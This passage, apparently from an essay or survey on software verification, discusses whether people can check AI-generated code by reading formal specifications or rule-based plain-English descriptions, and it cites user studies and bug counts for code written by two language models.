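Someone who knows what the program is for has to read the specification, or at least judge examples of what it allows. The usual argument for reading it instead of the code is that it is shorter. For example, the contract of `maximum` needs only two conditions, however complicated the routine is. Fonseca and colleagues say that developers gain confidence from inspecting a specification by hand because it is often smaller and simpler than the program.

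There is some evidence that specifications help readers. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated how well specifications helped them understand 14 functions from real projects. They rated the AI-written specifications well, with no significant difference from the reference ones. But all the students had training in the notation, and their ratings don't show that they understood the specifications correctly.

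Other studies suggest that people are poor judges of this. *STL* (2023) discusses tests of how well people can judge whether a system behaves as it should, using specifications in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how easy they are. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023), automotive engineers at Bosch also found formal notation and verification results hard to understand, though they thought formal methods could make their systems safer.

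Whether a non-specialist can check a specification depends largely on the formula. A shop manager could learn to read "0 ≤ `refunded` ≤ `paid`" in a minute, but probably not a page of temporal logic. An AI system can explain the page in plain English, but then the manager has to trust the explanation.

Omissions are hard to spot even for people who know the notation. Expert reviewers called the common-elements contract strong, although it was only two lines long. Fonseca and colleagues were looking for bugs when they read IronFleet's specification, yet they write that the missing guarantee was not obvious at first. A reader can check each stated condition and find nothing wrong, because the fault is a missing condition.

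Another option is to show people a plain-language description of what the program does. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates Python into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so the description is less likely to hide a mistake than a summary written freely by a model. For example, a user might read that the program skips records with a missing amount, which a weak specification wouldn't mention, and could then object.

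To find out how many bugs such a description could reveal, they collected bugs in programs written by two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Two experienced programmers judged that 156 of DeepSeek's 191 bugs and 169 of Opus's 203 were visible in the description. Between 43.6% and 46.7% of the visible bugs arose because the request left something unspecified. The rest of the bugs mostly involved technical details, such as how a library function treats its arguments, which a user without programming experience could hardly judge.

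These shares, a little over 80%, are an upper limit on what readers would find. The programmers had the failing tests and error messages, so they already knew something was wrong. An ordinary user would have to notice the problem unprompted in a long description. The system therefore uses a model to compare the description with the request, highlights suspicious lines and shows the user a question about each. It also turns conditions the user has approved into assertions and uses a tool to search for inputs that violate them.

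With this help, the share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark. The method did better than TiCoder, which asks users about test results. However, most of the users were simulated by a language model with access to a correct solution, so the intended behaviour was always clear, whereas the managers of the refund service did not always know what they wanted.

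Yuan and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, half of whom had little programming experience. The results fell within the range of the simulations, but each method had only 16 trials. Even in the simulations, where the user had the right answer, about a third of the programs in the hardest setting were wrong after the review.
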